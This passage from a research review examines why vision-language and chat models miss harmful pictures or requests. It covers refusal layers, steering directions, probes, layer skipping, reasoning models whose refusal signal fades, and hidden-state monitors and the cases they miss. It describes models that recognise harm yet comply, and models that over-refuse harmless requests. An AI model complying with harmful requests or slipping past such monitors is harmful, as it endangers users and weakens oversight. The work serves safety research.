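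Min and colleagues also studied pictures that a model identified correctly in only some of its attempts. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning of an unsuccessful attempt, just before the first wrong name. If the sentence pointed out a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, accuracy rose by 13 points. A general description of the picture added only 2. The model could detect the keys and had learned whose they were, but it often made the connection only once the detail was in words.

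## Harmful images that do not trigger a refusal learned on text

A model may fail to refuse a request about a picture if it recognises the picture's dangerous content too late, just as it may fail to name a pictured glacier's country if it recognises the glacier too late. Developers mostly use text to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests. After they add a vision encoder, the model often still refuses harmful text but complies when the same content appears in a picture.

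A harmful image may fail to trigger a refusal learned on text because the layers that start the refusal read the image tokens before those tokens represent the harm. Alternatively, the image tokens might never take a form that those layers respond to, or the harm might lie only in the combination of image and request.

### The same content as captions and as pictures

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of seven kinds of harmful content, including weapons, alcohol and bloodshed, and had a vision-language model write a caption for each. They then gave three models either the picture or the caption and asked them to describe the harmful content. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic response, averaged over the seven kinds.

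| Vision-language model | Its original language model, given the caption | The model itself, given the caption | The model itself, given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 34% | 33% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 24% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 76% | 75% | 4.6% |

Training on images left refusals of harmful text almost intact, but these refusals hardly carried over to pictures. The test is mild, since describing a glass of beer is harmless, and a caption may be more explicit than the picture. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a drop in refusals from 75 to under 5 percent.

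### The layers that start a refusal

To find where a refusal begins, Xu and colleagues used captions that the models did refuse. They applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer and measured how much each word $x$ gained over the layer below:

$$D_l(x) = \log \frac{P_l(x)}{P_{l-1}(x)}$$

The researchers identified the first layer in which an apology word such as "sorry" gained more than any other word in the vocabulary. Attention from the last position to the harmful words peaked in about the same layers. Blocking that attention five layers at a time weakened the models' defences most in the layers that the first method had identified. These layers therefore carry information from the harmful words to the last position. However, the prompt told the models to apologise if the input was toxic, so the layers may partly be carrying out this instruction.

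Xu and colleagues then compared pictures with their captions inside that window. They averaged the states of all image tokens, did the same for the caption, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages. It was much lower than the similarity calculated for the same pairs by CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text. They conclude that the refusal layers cannot interpret the picture as they would interpret text. But cosine similarities from different models have no common scale. The similarity between each picture and an unrelated caption, measured in the same model, would be a better baseline.

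### Adding the caption to the picture

Their intervention gives stronger evidence. They added the caption's average state to every image token:

$$\tilde h_i^l = h_i^l + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_j^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the state of image token $i$ after layer $l$, and $t_1^l, \dots, t_m^l$ are the states of the caption's tokens. The models then defended themselves against harmful pictures far more often, especially when the researchers added the states in the refusal layers.

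The refusal mechanism can thus respond to information at the image positions if that information comes from text. This doesn't show that the picture's own states formed too late, because the added information came from a caption and the method could work even if the model never recognised what was in the picture. Adding the states of a harmless caption would show how much of the effect depends on the harmful content.

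Xu and colleagues next trained a model so that its image states resembled caption states in every layer. During training, the model also received a related text $R$ that a search system had retrieved for the picture. With $I_l$, $C_l$ and $R_l$ for the average states of the picture, its caption and the retrieved text, the added training objective was to minimise

$$\sum_l \Big( -\cos(I_l, C_l) + \log\big[1 + e^{\,\cos(R_l, C_l) - \cos(I_l, C_l)}\big] \Big)$$

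The first term pulls the picture towards its caption. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the picture is. Both terms were added to the usual training on images, with no examples of refused pictures.

The trained model avoided toxic responses to 21 percent of harmful pictures on average, compared with 0.9 percent for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. That language model reached 34 percent when given captions, so the method recovered a little over half of that performance. Performance on ordinary visual tasks stayed about the same. Giving retrieved text to an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 model hardly helped, so the gain probably didn't come just from harmful words in the prompt, even though the retrieval collection included 5,000 harmful texts. Because the training objective covers all layers, the result doesn't show whether the image states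 had to match text in earlier layers or just more closely.

### What changed in newer models

These results come from an earlier generation of models, which had little safety training on images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, pairing each harmful picture with the same neutrally worded request. Refusal rates ranged from 10 percent in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93 percent in Qwen3.5-9B.

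In each model, the researchers found between 48 and 130 neurons that contributed to refusals of harmful text. When they set these neurons to their average values on safe requests, refusals of the harmful pictures fell by 20 percentage points on average. So part of the mechanism for refusing harmful text also works for pictures in these models. When they repeated the search with pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect on new pictures.

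One of their measurements fits the timing explanation. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, they chose layer 12 as the best for separating harmful from safe text, and layer 20 for pictures. But the signals may form in other layers.

### Directions taken from refused text

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are harmless as text but unsafe when combined with the picture. To locate the refusal layers, they took the average difference between the model's internal states for refused harmful text and those for ordinary requests, then added it to the states for ordinary requests one layer at a time. The tendency to refuse rose most when they added it in layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, and in layers 20 to 48 of Gemma-3-12B.

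To restore refusals, they calculated a second direction, from unsafe picture requests that the model had answered to harmful text that it had refused:

$$v^l = \mu^l_{\text{refused text}} - \mu^l_{\text{answered picture}}$$

Here $\mu^l$ is the average state after layer $l$. Adding $v^l$ to the unsafe picture requests made refusal more likely at many layers, but it often did the same to harmless requests. The researchers therefore looked for the layer where the two effects differed most, which was layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, just before the refusal layers. They then trained the direction to keep its effect on risky inputs while disturbing harmless ones as little as possible, without changing the models' weights.

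| | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after | Gemma-3-12B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, harmless text with an unsafe picture (VLSBench) | 34% → 1.5% | 69% → 3.0% |
| Unsafe responses, text and picture each harmless alone (SIUO) | 47% → 20% | 69% → 23% |
| Score on ordinary visual questions (MME) | 2390 → 2389 | 2111 → 2084 |
| Score on open-ended visual requests (L-Bench) | 95.1 → 94.0 | 81.7 → 81.3 |

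Performance on harmless inputs fell only a little. In Gemma-3-12B, the untrained direction had lowered the MME score to 2002, so the additional training helped preserve performance. The share of SIUO responses that were both safe and helpful also rose from 38 to 70 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, which indiscriminate refusal could not achieve. But MME and L-Bench mostly test ordinary pictures, so they don't measure whether the model now refuses legitimate questions about pictures that merely look dangerous.

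The researchers took their training examples of unsafe pictures from VLSBench, which may make the result in the first row look better than it should. When they trained on SIUO instead, the unsafe rate on VLSBench was still only about 3 percent in both models. But on another set of harmless requests with unsafe pictures, the rate remained at about 64 percent. That test counted only refusals as safe, so it may have classified responses that gave a suitable warning as unsafe.

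Xiao and colleagues also looked at why the models failed. In explicit harmful requests, harmful words received 16 percent of the refusal layers' attention to text. In the failed picture cases, image tokens with a harmful meaning received 3 percent of the attention to the image. The two figures are hard to compare because a picture has many more tokens. The more useful finding is that at least some of the harmful content was present in the image states, since the researchers could identify these tokens with Krojer and colleagues' method of matching image tokens to words.

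In 63% of the inspected failures, the response addressed the risky element but raised no safety concern. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B identified a firearm and still answered the question about it. The main problem in such cases may be that recognition did not lead to refusal. Late recognition could also have contributed, because a model might not identify an object until it is writing its reply.

### Whether the refusal signal appears later for pictures

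*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured timing more directly. At each layer, it converted the state at the last position into a score for each word in the vocabulary, then calculated the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector with a 1 for each word typical of refusals and a 0 for every other word.

The refusal signal was strong for direct harmful requests but weaker for indirect ones, where it peaked in later layers. It peaked later still when the request included a generated picture. The model complied more often the later the signal peaked.

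This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a delayed refusal signal for pictures. But direct requests with matching pictures kept a strong signal, so the delay came partly from indirect wording and not from the picture alone. A signal may also peak late because it is weak, and a weak signal could lead to compliance whatever its timing. The measurement was taken at the last position, where a refusal only has to form in time to affect the first word of the reply, so it does not show when the image tokens came to represent the harm.

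### A signal that may never form

If the image states never take the required form, no later layer will contain a usable signal. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell safe from unsafe requests. The probes were about 90 percent accurate in the middle layers with captions but reached only about 65 percent with pictures. Safe and unsafe picture requests remained mixed even in deeper layers. Probes trained on captions classified about 70 percent of the unsafe picture requests as safe.

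This result does not rule out a late signal, though it seems to favour an absent one. These probes were also applied at the last position, which would lack the signal in every layer if it had attended to the image tokens before the signal formed there.

Zou and colleagues found that adding a picture moved the last position's state towards the direction of safe text. To correct this, they calculated the difference between the picture's state $x_{\text{pic}}$ and the caption's state $x_{\text{cap}}$, and removed the part of it that lies along the safety direction $s$:

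$$\hat x = x_{\text{pic}} - \frac{(x_{\text{pic}} - x_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\, s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat x \cdot s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot s$, so the method replaces the picture's position on the safety scale with the caption's. The method reduced harmful responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 45 to 38 percent on one type of picture and from 69 to 40 percent on another. Like the experiment of Xu and colleagues, this result shows that information from text can restore some refusals, whether the picture's own signal was late or absent. The method worked poorly on newer models when Xiao and colleagues tried it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the unsafe rate on VLSBench went from 34 to 35 percent.

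Some of the shift in refusal does not depend on what a picture shows. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white image to harmful and harmless requests. This clearly changed the tendency to refuse in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven more permissive. Where the tendency clearly changed for both kinds of request, it always moved in the same direction for both. A blank image has no harmful content that a model could represent too late, so comparisons between text and pictures need a blank image as a baseline.

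The study disputes Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues selected requests that models nearly always refuse in text, so the refusal rate had little room to increase.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which layers matter for the image's effect in Qwen3-VL-8B by blocking later positions from attending to the image, nine layers at a time. Blocking attention in any of the first three groups of layers reduced the additional refusals, but blocking it in the last nine layers made no clear difference. If the same is true of harmful content, its representation would have to form in the image tokens before about layer 27 to affect refusal.

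### Harm that only the combination reveals

Sometimes a picture and a request are harmful only in combination. If the picture comes first, its tokens cannot represent the combined harm in any layer, because they cannot attend to the text that follows. Only the tokens of the request, or later ones, can represent it. Better or earlier image representations could help the model identify what is in the picture, but it would still have to combine this with the request.

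*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested whether a model represents such combinations. Each group of four test cases paired a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act, and only the request to act in the hazardous scene was unsafe. No rule that used only the picture or only the text could rank the unsafe case first in more than half of the groups. A probe on an intermediate state that combined both ranked it first in 96 percent. The information needed to identify the unsafe case can therefore be present before the output, whether or not the model uses it.

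The paper also shows why many older tests cannot establish this. On a common set of harmless and harmful requests, a probe given a grey image in place of each photograph still used the text to separate harmless from harmful requests almost perfectly. The same problem could affect a detector of harmful pictures if its harmless examples come from a different test with different wording, as they did in *HiddenDetect*.

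The explanation may also depend on the model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants on harmful requests in an audio-to-text setting and checked separately whether they understood the harm. Open models often neither understood it nor refused. Gemini-3-flash-preview understood the harm in 71 percent of the requests but answered half, and it understood the harm in most of the cases where it gave an unsafe answer.

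### An experiment to separate late from absent

Back-patching the image tokens could distinguish these two explanations. A researcher would choose harmful pictures that a model describes correctly but does not refuse, then copy the image tokens' states from an upper layer to one below the refusal layers, for example from layer 28 to layer 14 in Qwen3-VL-8B. If the harmful meaning forms too late, the model should refuse more often. If it never takes a usable form, copying from any upper layer should not increase refusals, but adding states from a caption should.

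The researcher would have to use the same pair of layers for every picture, to avoid counting lucky successes. Inserting late states from harmless pictures in the same way would show whether any large disturbance makes the model refuse. The frozen version of back-patching would rule out the effect of extra processing. If the harm arises only from the combination of picture and request, the researcher would have to place the picture before the request and copy the states of the request's tokens instead.

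No published study seems to have done this for refusals. The interventions that restored refusals of pictures all used states from text, so they don't show whether the model's own upper layers ever contain what the refusal layers need.

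## Requests recognised as harmful without a refusal

A language model can comply with a harmful plain-text request even though its hidden states represent the request as harmful. Sometimes this representation forms too late to prevent compliance, as may also happen with some pictures. In other cases it forms before the model starts its response, but the model complies anyway.

### What an internal sign of harm needs to change the reply

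Chat models receive a conversation in a fixed format called the chat template. The template adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens.

Suppose a 32-layer model represents a request as harmful in layer 12, at the request's last word. This representation leads to a refusal only if it meets three conditions. It must form before the model has determined its reply. It must be at a position and layer that later computation reads, for instance because the template tokens attend to the last word in layers 14 to 18. And it must affect the parts of the model that produce refusals.

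A simplified calculation shows how the last condition can fail on its own. Let an attention head copy the state $h$ from the last word after multiplying it by a matrix $W$, and let the tendency to refuse depend on how far the result points along a direction $r$. If recognising the harm adds a vector $u$ with strength $\alpha$ to $h$, the tendency to refuse changes by

$$r \cdot W(h + \alpha u) - r \cdot W h = \alpha\,(r \cdot W u)$$

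If $r \cdot Wu$ is zero, even a very strong harm signal does not change the reply, although a probe for $u$ would easily detect it. Moving the signal to an earlier layer would not help either.

The point at which a reply counts as settled varies between prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looks for this point in models that reason before they answer by cutting off the written reasoning after each sentence and letting the model finish it ten times. The study used prompts for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, but the outcome hardly varied once the reasoning was complete. For such prompts, a sign of harm that forms midway through the reasoning could still affect the outcome.

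### Refusals partway through an answer

In *The Safety Reminder* (2025), Tang, Xin and colleagues gave two vision-language models harmful requests and recorded where in each reply the refusal wording appeared. As they allowed longer replies, the refusals clustered more towards the end. The models often produced harmful content before objecting to it, which the researchers call "delayed safety awareness".

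They suggest two causes. A model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue it, because a continuation is more probable than an abrupt refusal. And as the model writes about a picture, it puts some of the content into words, which it can recognise as harmful more easily than image tokens. The second cause would be a case of late recognition. But the study measured where refusals appear in the reply, not when the model internally represents the harm. A model may recognise the harm from the start and still put its warning in the last paragraph, where warnings often go.

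Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, looked at hidden states instead. They paused harmful and harmless answers at various lengths and inserted the assistant header, the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. They compared the hidden state at the header with the state at the last word of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the header states for harmful and harmless answers overlapped at the start and separated more clearly as the answers grew, while the states at the last word became harder to separate.

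The separation may grow because a longer harmful answer contains more harmful text, not because the model was slow to recognise the request. The overlap at the start also appears in a plot that reduces thousands of numbers to two, which can hide differences that a probe on the full state would find.

Across many models, probes at the header were over 99.5 percent accurate on held-out conversations and consistently better than probes at the last written word, even though the same text was available at both positions. At the last written word, the model is mainly predicting the next word of a sentence, while at the header it is preparing to start a reply, which is where safety training has mostly taught it to refuse.

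Inserting the header also made models more likely to refuse. Without it, Gemma 2 9B almost never stopped on its own when it was 500 tokens into a harmful answer written by another model. When the header was inserted and the models continued for up to 20 tokens, most of the well-aligned ones refused more than 95 percent of the time, without any further training. The earlier text therefore contained the information the models needed to refuse, but they did not use it when they simply continued the answer. This is a failure of the second condition and has little to do with the number of layers.

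Tang and colleagues produced a similar effect by training a four-token insert to make a model reconsider its answer. They added the insert whenever a detector on the hidden states flagged harm. The share of harmful replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 76 to 3 percent on three tests. Because they trained the insert on examples of refusals, it may have added something new to the model's behaviour, so the untrained header is better evidence that the model already recognised the harm.

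Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar sequence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model began to answer a dangerous request before it recognised the danger, and it refused only after finishing its sentence.

### Signals that fade during reasoning

Reasoning models can lose a sign of refusal that they had while reading the request. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They took directions associated with refusal from the chat models and measured how far each model's states pointed along them:

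$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{h_i^1 \cdot v^1 + h_i^2 \cdot v^2 + \dots + h_i^L \cdot v^L}{L}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is again the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $v^l$ is the refusal direction for that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers in the model. While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models scored fairly close to the chat models. At the first token of the reply, the chat models' scores stayed high, but the reasoning models' scores dropped sharply. Relative to the size of the scores, the gap widened by 189 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair and 100 percent in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, but only 20 percent in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

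The first word of the reply may partly explain the drop. Most replies from the reasoning models began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse, whereas a chat model that refuses begins with the refusal. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the first token and measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply.

| Change at the start of the reasoning | 7B reasoning model | 8B reasoning model |
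|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The first word is "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Refusal direction added to the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |

A single word made a large difference, so the reply was not yet fixed when these models finished processing the request. The experiment does not show that the first token is uniquely sensitive, because the researchers did not try the same changes later in the reasoning.

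Another test did compare positions, using a trained token in place of the first word. In the 8B model, this token reduced harmful replies to 2.2 percent, while a token trained the same way but placed before the request left them at 41.9 percent. But a token before the request cannot attend to it, and so could not respond to the harm in it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that coming after the request matters than that the exact position does. The token that replaced the first word also made the models refuse more harmless requests, 37 percent instead of 13 in the 7B model.

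In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it to every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the value found in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning.

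They traced the collapse to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score at those tokens. Disabling 3 percent of these heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10 percent. In these models, the sign of refusal formed many tokens before the answer and other components then counteracted it, so forming it earlier would not have protected it.

The two studies tested some of the same models, but one found the loss at the start of the reasoning and the other at the end. Both could be right if the signal drops, recovers and drops again. They also measured different things. Yang and colleagues averaged over all layers, while Yin and colleagues used the last layer and a probe trained on the final tokens of sequences. In the middle of the reasoning, that probe may react to any discussion of harm.

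### What happens when a model skips layers

If refusals depend on particular layers, removing those layers should affect refusals even when the model still recognises harm. Some systems save computation by skipping layers that seem unnecessary for individual tokens. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two such systems, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, both based on the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. The original model gave unsafe responses to 8.3 percent of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 41.7 percent for FlexiDepth and 31.3 percent for DiffSkip. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

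FlexiDepth skips layers only in the upper half of the model, from 17 to 32. To find out when the skipped layers matter, Li and Harris restored all of them during prompt processing, during answer generation, or during both.

| Layers restored | Unsafe responses, WildJailbreak | Unsafe responses, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
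| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring only the layers that process the prompt recovered most of the safety, but it also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. Part of the gain may therefore be a general tendency to refuse. With all layers restored, the model again refused most harmful requests and few harmless ones.

These results may be compatible with the earlier layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, despite the apparent conflict. In those experiments, the upper half of the model hardly affected later positions. But the last token of the prompt belongs to the reading phase, and the upper layers at that position directly determine the first word of the reply. Restoring the skipped layers there might account for much of the improvement. Restoring them at every other position instead would show whether later tokens also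 need what the upper layers compute about the request.

Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 lowered the unsafe rate from 50.0 to 21.9 percent. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9 percent, and restoring layer 32 did not lower it at all. The amount of extra computation was the same each time, so the choice of layer must matter. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, so small differences between layers mean little.

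The researchers trained a probe at each layer, on the last token of the prompt, to test whether recognising harm required the skipped layers. By layer 16, before any skipping begins, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive harm score at layer 20, with 12 layers left to run, and still got a harmful answer. The probe may partly reflect the wording of the prompts, as with probes for valid conclusions, but the scores show at least that the model's activations for these 62 prompts resembled those for harmful requests.

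Changing a single later layer also reversed the outcome in rare cases. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer turned compliance into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals did not change. When the outcome did change, the model had typically recognised the harm before that layer.

Li and Harris also took the layer-16 state at the last token of a harmful request and inserted it into a harmless request on the same subject. The model first said that it could not provide the tutorial, then gave the harmless help anyway. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect. The layer-16 state can therefore influence refusal, so harm and refusal are connected in this model, though evidently too weakly to produce a refusal every time.

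SafeDepth learns which layers to run for each token, using complete responses as feedback. It lowered the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak from FlexiDepth's 41.7 percent to 30.2 percent with 24.5 percent less computation. The best paths sometimes skipped layers that FlexiDepth had run, which is further evidence that running more layers is not always safer. The original model was much safer than either, with an unsafe rate of 8.3 percent.

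### Separate directions for harm and refusal

A model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it because it represents harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token. They located two groups of states, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which group the states resembled when the model wrongly accepted or refused a request.

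When the model accepted a harmful request, its state at the end of the request was closer to its states for other harmful requests, but at the last template token it was closer to its states for accepted requests. When the model refused a harmless request, its state resembled those for harmless requests at the end of the request and those for refused requests a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the harmfulness and refusal directions causally, and found that adding either one to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. To tell the two apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction may have favoured "No" simply because "No" is a negative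 word, but the harmfulness direction worked against that tendency, so it must carry something other than refusal.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared the harmfulness and refusal directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were most similar at around layer 12 and became less similar in later layers, especially from layer 20 to layer 28. Where they are nearly at right angles, a request can score high on harmfulness and low on refusal. The researchers found this pattern in one of three kinds of prompt written to defeat safety training. Another kind had the reverse pattern, and the third lacked both signals.

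The prompts that activate one signal without the other are better evidence of a weak connection than the angle between the two directions. The directions come from different positions, and the attention heads that connect those positions can turn one direction into another, so the angle alone does not show whether one influences the other. In the formula above, $r \cdot u$ can be zero while $r \cdot Wu$ is large.

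Chua and colleagues also measured both signals while the model was writing harmful answers. For two of the three kinds of prompt, both signals became strong during the answer, which the researchers think was too late to change it. They measured each signal at the token where it peaked for that kind of prompt, so the signals look stronger than they are at a typical token. But a strong refusal signal in the middle of a harmful answer does show that such a signal is not enough to stop the answer.

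HARC is a training method that tries to repair the connection. On harmful requests, it penalises the model if either signal falls below a margin $m$:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each $p$ is the cosine similarity between a state and the corresponding direction. It applies the same penalty during the reply, trains the model on written refusals, and keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones. The table compares it with training on the same data without the added penalties.

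| | Original model | Written refusals only | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful replies | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful replies | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless requests refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the drop in harmful replies. HARC's clearest advantage is that the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and some of that may come from keeping predictions on those requests stable rather than from linking the two signals. The formula requires both signals to be present but has no term that makes one depend on the other.

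The method helped least with the prompts that produced neither signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful replies to these prompts fell only from 35 to 29 percent. Improving the connection between recognition and refusal helps little if the model does not recognise the harm.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how much of a model's moral understanding its refusals use. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the representation of moral content formed before safety training. Safety training rotated this representation once but otherwise left it intact. The refusal direction formed mostly during later training. Its similarity to the closest equivalent in the earlier model was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

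He then swapped parts of the moral representation between 42 matched pairs of requests. The larger the part he swapped, the more the model's moral judgements changed. Swapping the single direction for harm also changed its tendency to refuse, but swapping more than that had no further effect on refusal. The model might therefore not refuse a request that it would judge wrong for a reason other than harm. This may not hold for all models, since refusals in Llama 3.1 8B depended on a broader range of moral content.

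### Failures without any lateness

The harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues' models accepted are the clearest failures not caused by a representation forming too late. The representation of harm was present at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, and every template token could attend to that position. Further training that taught models to accept harmful requests left this representation largely unchanged, and affected how the models used it rather than when it formed.

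Refusals of harmless requests support the same conclusion, because late recognition of harm cannot explain why a model refuses a request that it represents as harmless.

Behavioural studies find a similar gap between judgement and action. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open models correctly identified a harm and still gave guidance that would further it. The rate was 4 percent for trafficking, 39 percent for labour abuses and 79 percent for surveillance. A general shortage of layers is unlikely to explain these differences unless models recognise surveillance much later than trafficking. It seems more likely that safety training covered trafficking more thoroughly, or that models judge surveillance to be wrong without representing it as the kind of harm that triggers refusals.

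A model can recognise a request as harmful when asked, yet fail to make that judgement while it acts. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that carry out tasks on websites. When shown the pages from a task and asked whether to proceed, agents that reasoned first chose to stop in 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of matched harmless ones. Yet the agents often completed the harmful tasks. Asking them at the final confirmation reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points for agents that reasoned first and 5.3 points for those that did not.

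At the final confirmation, the agents chose to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks if the decisive fact was on the current screen, but in only 2 to 14 percent if they had read it in an email several screens before. In the second case, the agents had the information early but no longer used it when they had to decide.

### Monitors that read hidden states

A monitor that reads hidden states can act on a sign of harm that the model itself does not use. The developer chooses which layer and position the monitor reads, so the sign can form outside the model's own reading window. The sign also does not have to be connected to refusal, because the monitor can stop the reply directly. Timing still matters, but less than it does for the model. If the system holds back text until the monitor has checked it, a sign that forms at the 30th token of a reply can keep all 30 tokens from reaching the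 user.

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports an example in a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Inserting the header often failed to produce a refusal, but a probe on the header's hidden state still detected nearly all harmful answers at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens.

A probe for refusal at the last template token would tend to miss harmful requests that the model wrongly accepts, because the state there reflects whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues instead built a monitor from the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. On persuasively phrased harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted, the monitor was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

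Monitors of this kind are moving into practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than text classifiers. *Undercurrent* (2026) is software for running probes on live models, including probes that can abort a reply. Because servers process pieces of many conversations at once, the software tracks which hidden state belongs to which user.

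A developer can also create a position where the information is easier to read. In the method studied by *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), the system copies the model's stored states, appends a short instruction after the user's message, reads one hidden state there and discards the copy, so the conversation is unaffected. Inserting an assistant header works similarly.

Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. Tang and colleagues' detector checked every 16 tokens, up to 16 times in a 256-token reply, and flagged a conversation if any check exceeded the threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it caught 98.5 percent of harmful prompts but also flagged about 14 percent of harmless ones. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of $p$ per check would give

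$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

per reply, so a rate of just 0.9 percent per check would be enough to reach 14 percent. If one request in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged conversations would be. Probes at the assistant header did much better in this respect, with almost no false alarms on standard tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

A monitor also depends on the model representing the harm. The prompts that produced neither signal in *HARC* would probably get past a monitor that checks for the same two directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the direction for harmfulness can differ between kinds of risk, while the direction for refusal is more uniform. A monitor trained on requests about weapons might therefore miss fraud, even if the model recognises both.

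## Sending late information back to early layers

Back-patching returns a late state to an early layer, but it requires a second run of the prompt and a researcher to choose the layers. If late formation causes many failures, a model with a permanent route from its late layers to its early ones should fail less often. Every language model already has one such route, through the words it writes. Researchers have also built models with routes that carry more information, either by passing a late state to the next position or by running the layers again at the same position. All of these routes also lengthen the computation, so an improvement does not by itself show that late formation was the problem.

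### Written words, filler tokens and repeated prompts

When a model writes "John Lennon" before naming his spouse, every layer that stores facts about Lennon can use the name, but the name omits much of the information in the model's internal state. Suppose the model gives "John" a probability of 60 percent and another musician's first name 30 percent. Once it writes "John", the next position starts from the same vector as if the model had been certain. Later positions can still retrieve traces of the alternative through attention, but their early layers cannot access its late-layer representation.

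Tirosh and colleagues point out that a model may therefore have to repeat work or drop possible continuations. They cite a theoretical result on finding whether a path connects two points in a graph. A two-layer transformer that feeds back whole states can follow many paths at once, so it needs as many steps as the graph's diameter. Following a single path takes quadratically more steps.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, also let a model do more computation, but they do not carry late information back to early layers. Unlike a written word, which is chosen using the last layer's output, the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out. Each step that depends on the previous one must therefore still happen in a later layer, so the dots only add parallel computation.

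Repeating the prompt has the same limit, though it can fix problems of word order. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "bank" cannot attend to "river", which comes later, but "bank" in a second copy of the sentence can attend to "river" in the first. If the word's meaning takes 18 layers to settle even with every clue available, it will still settle only at layer 18 in the second copy.

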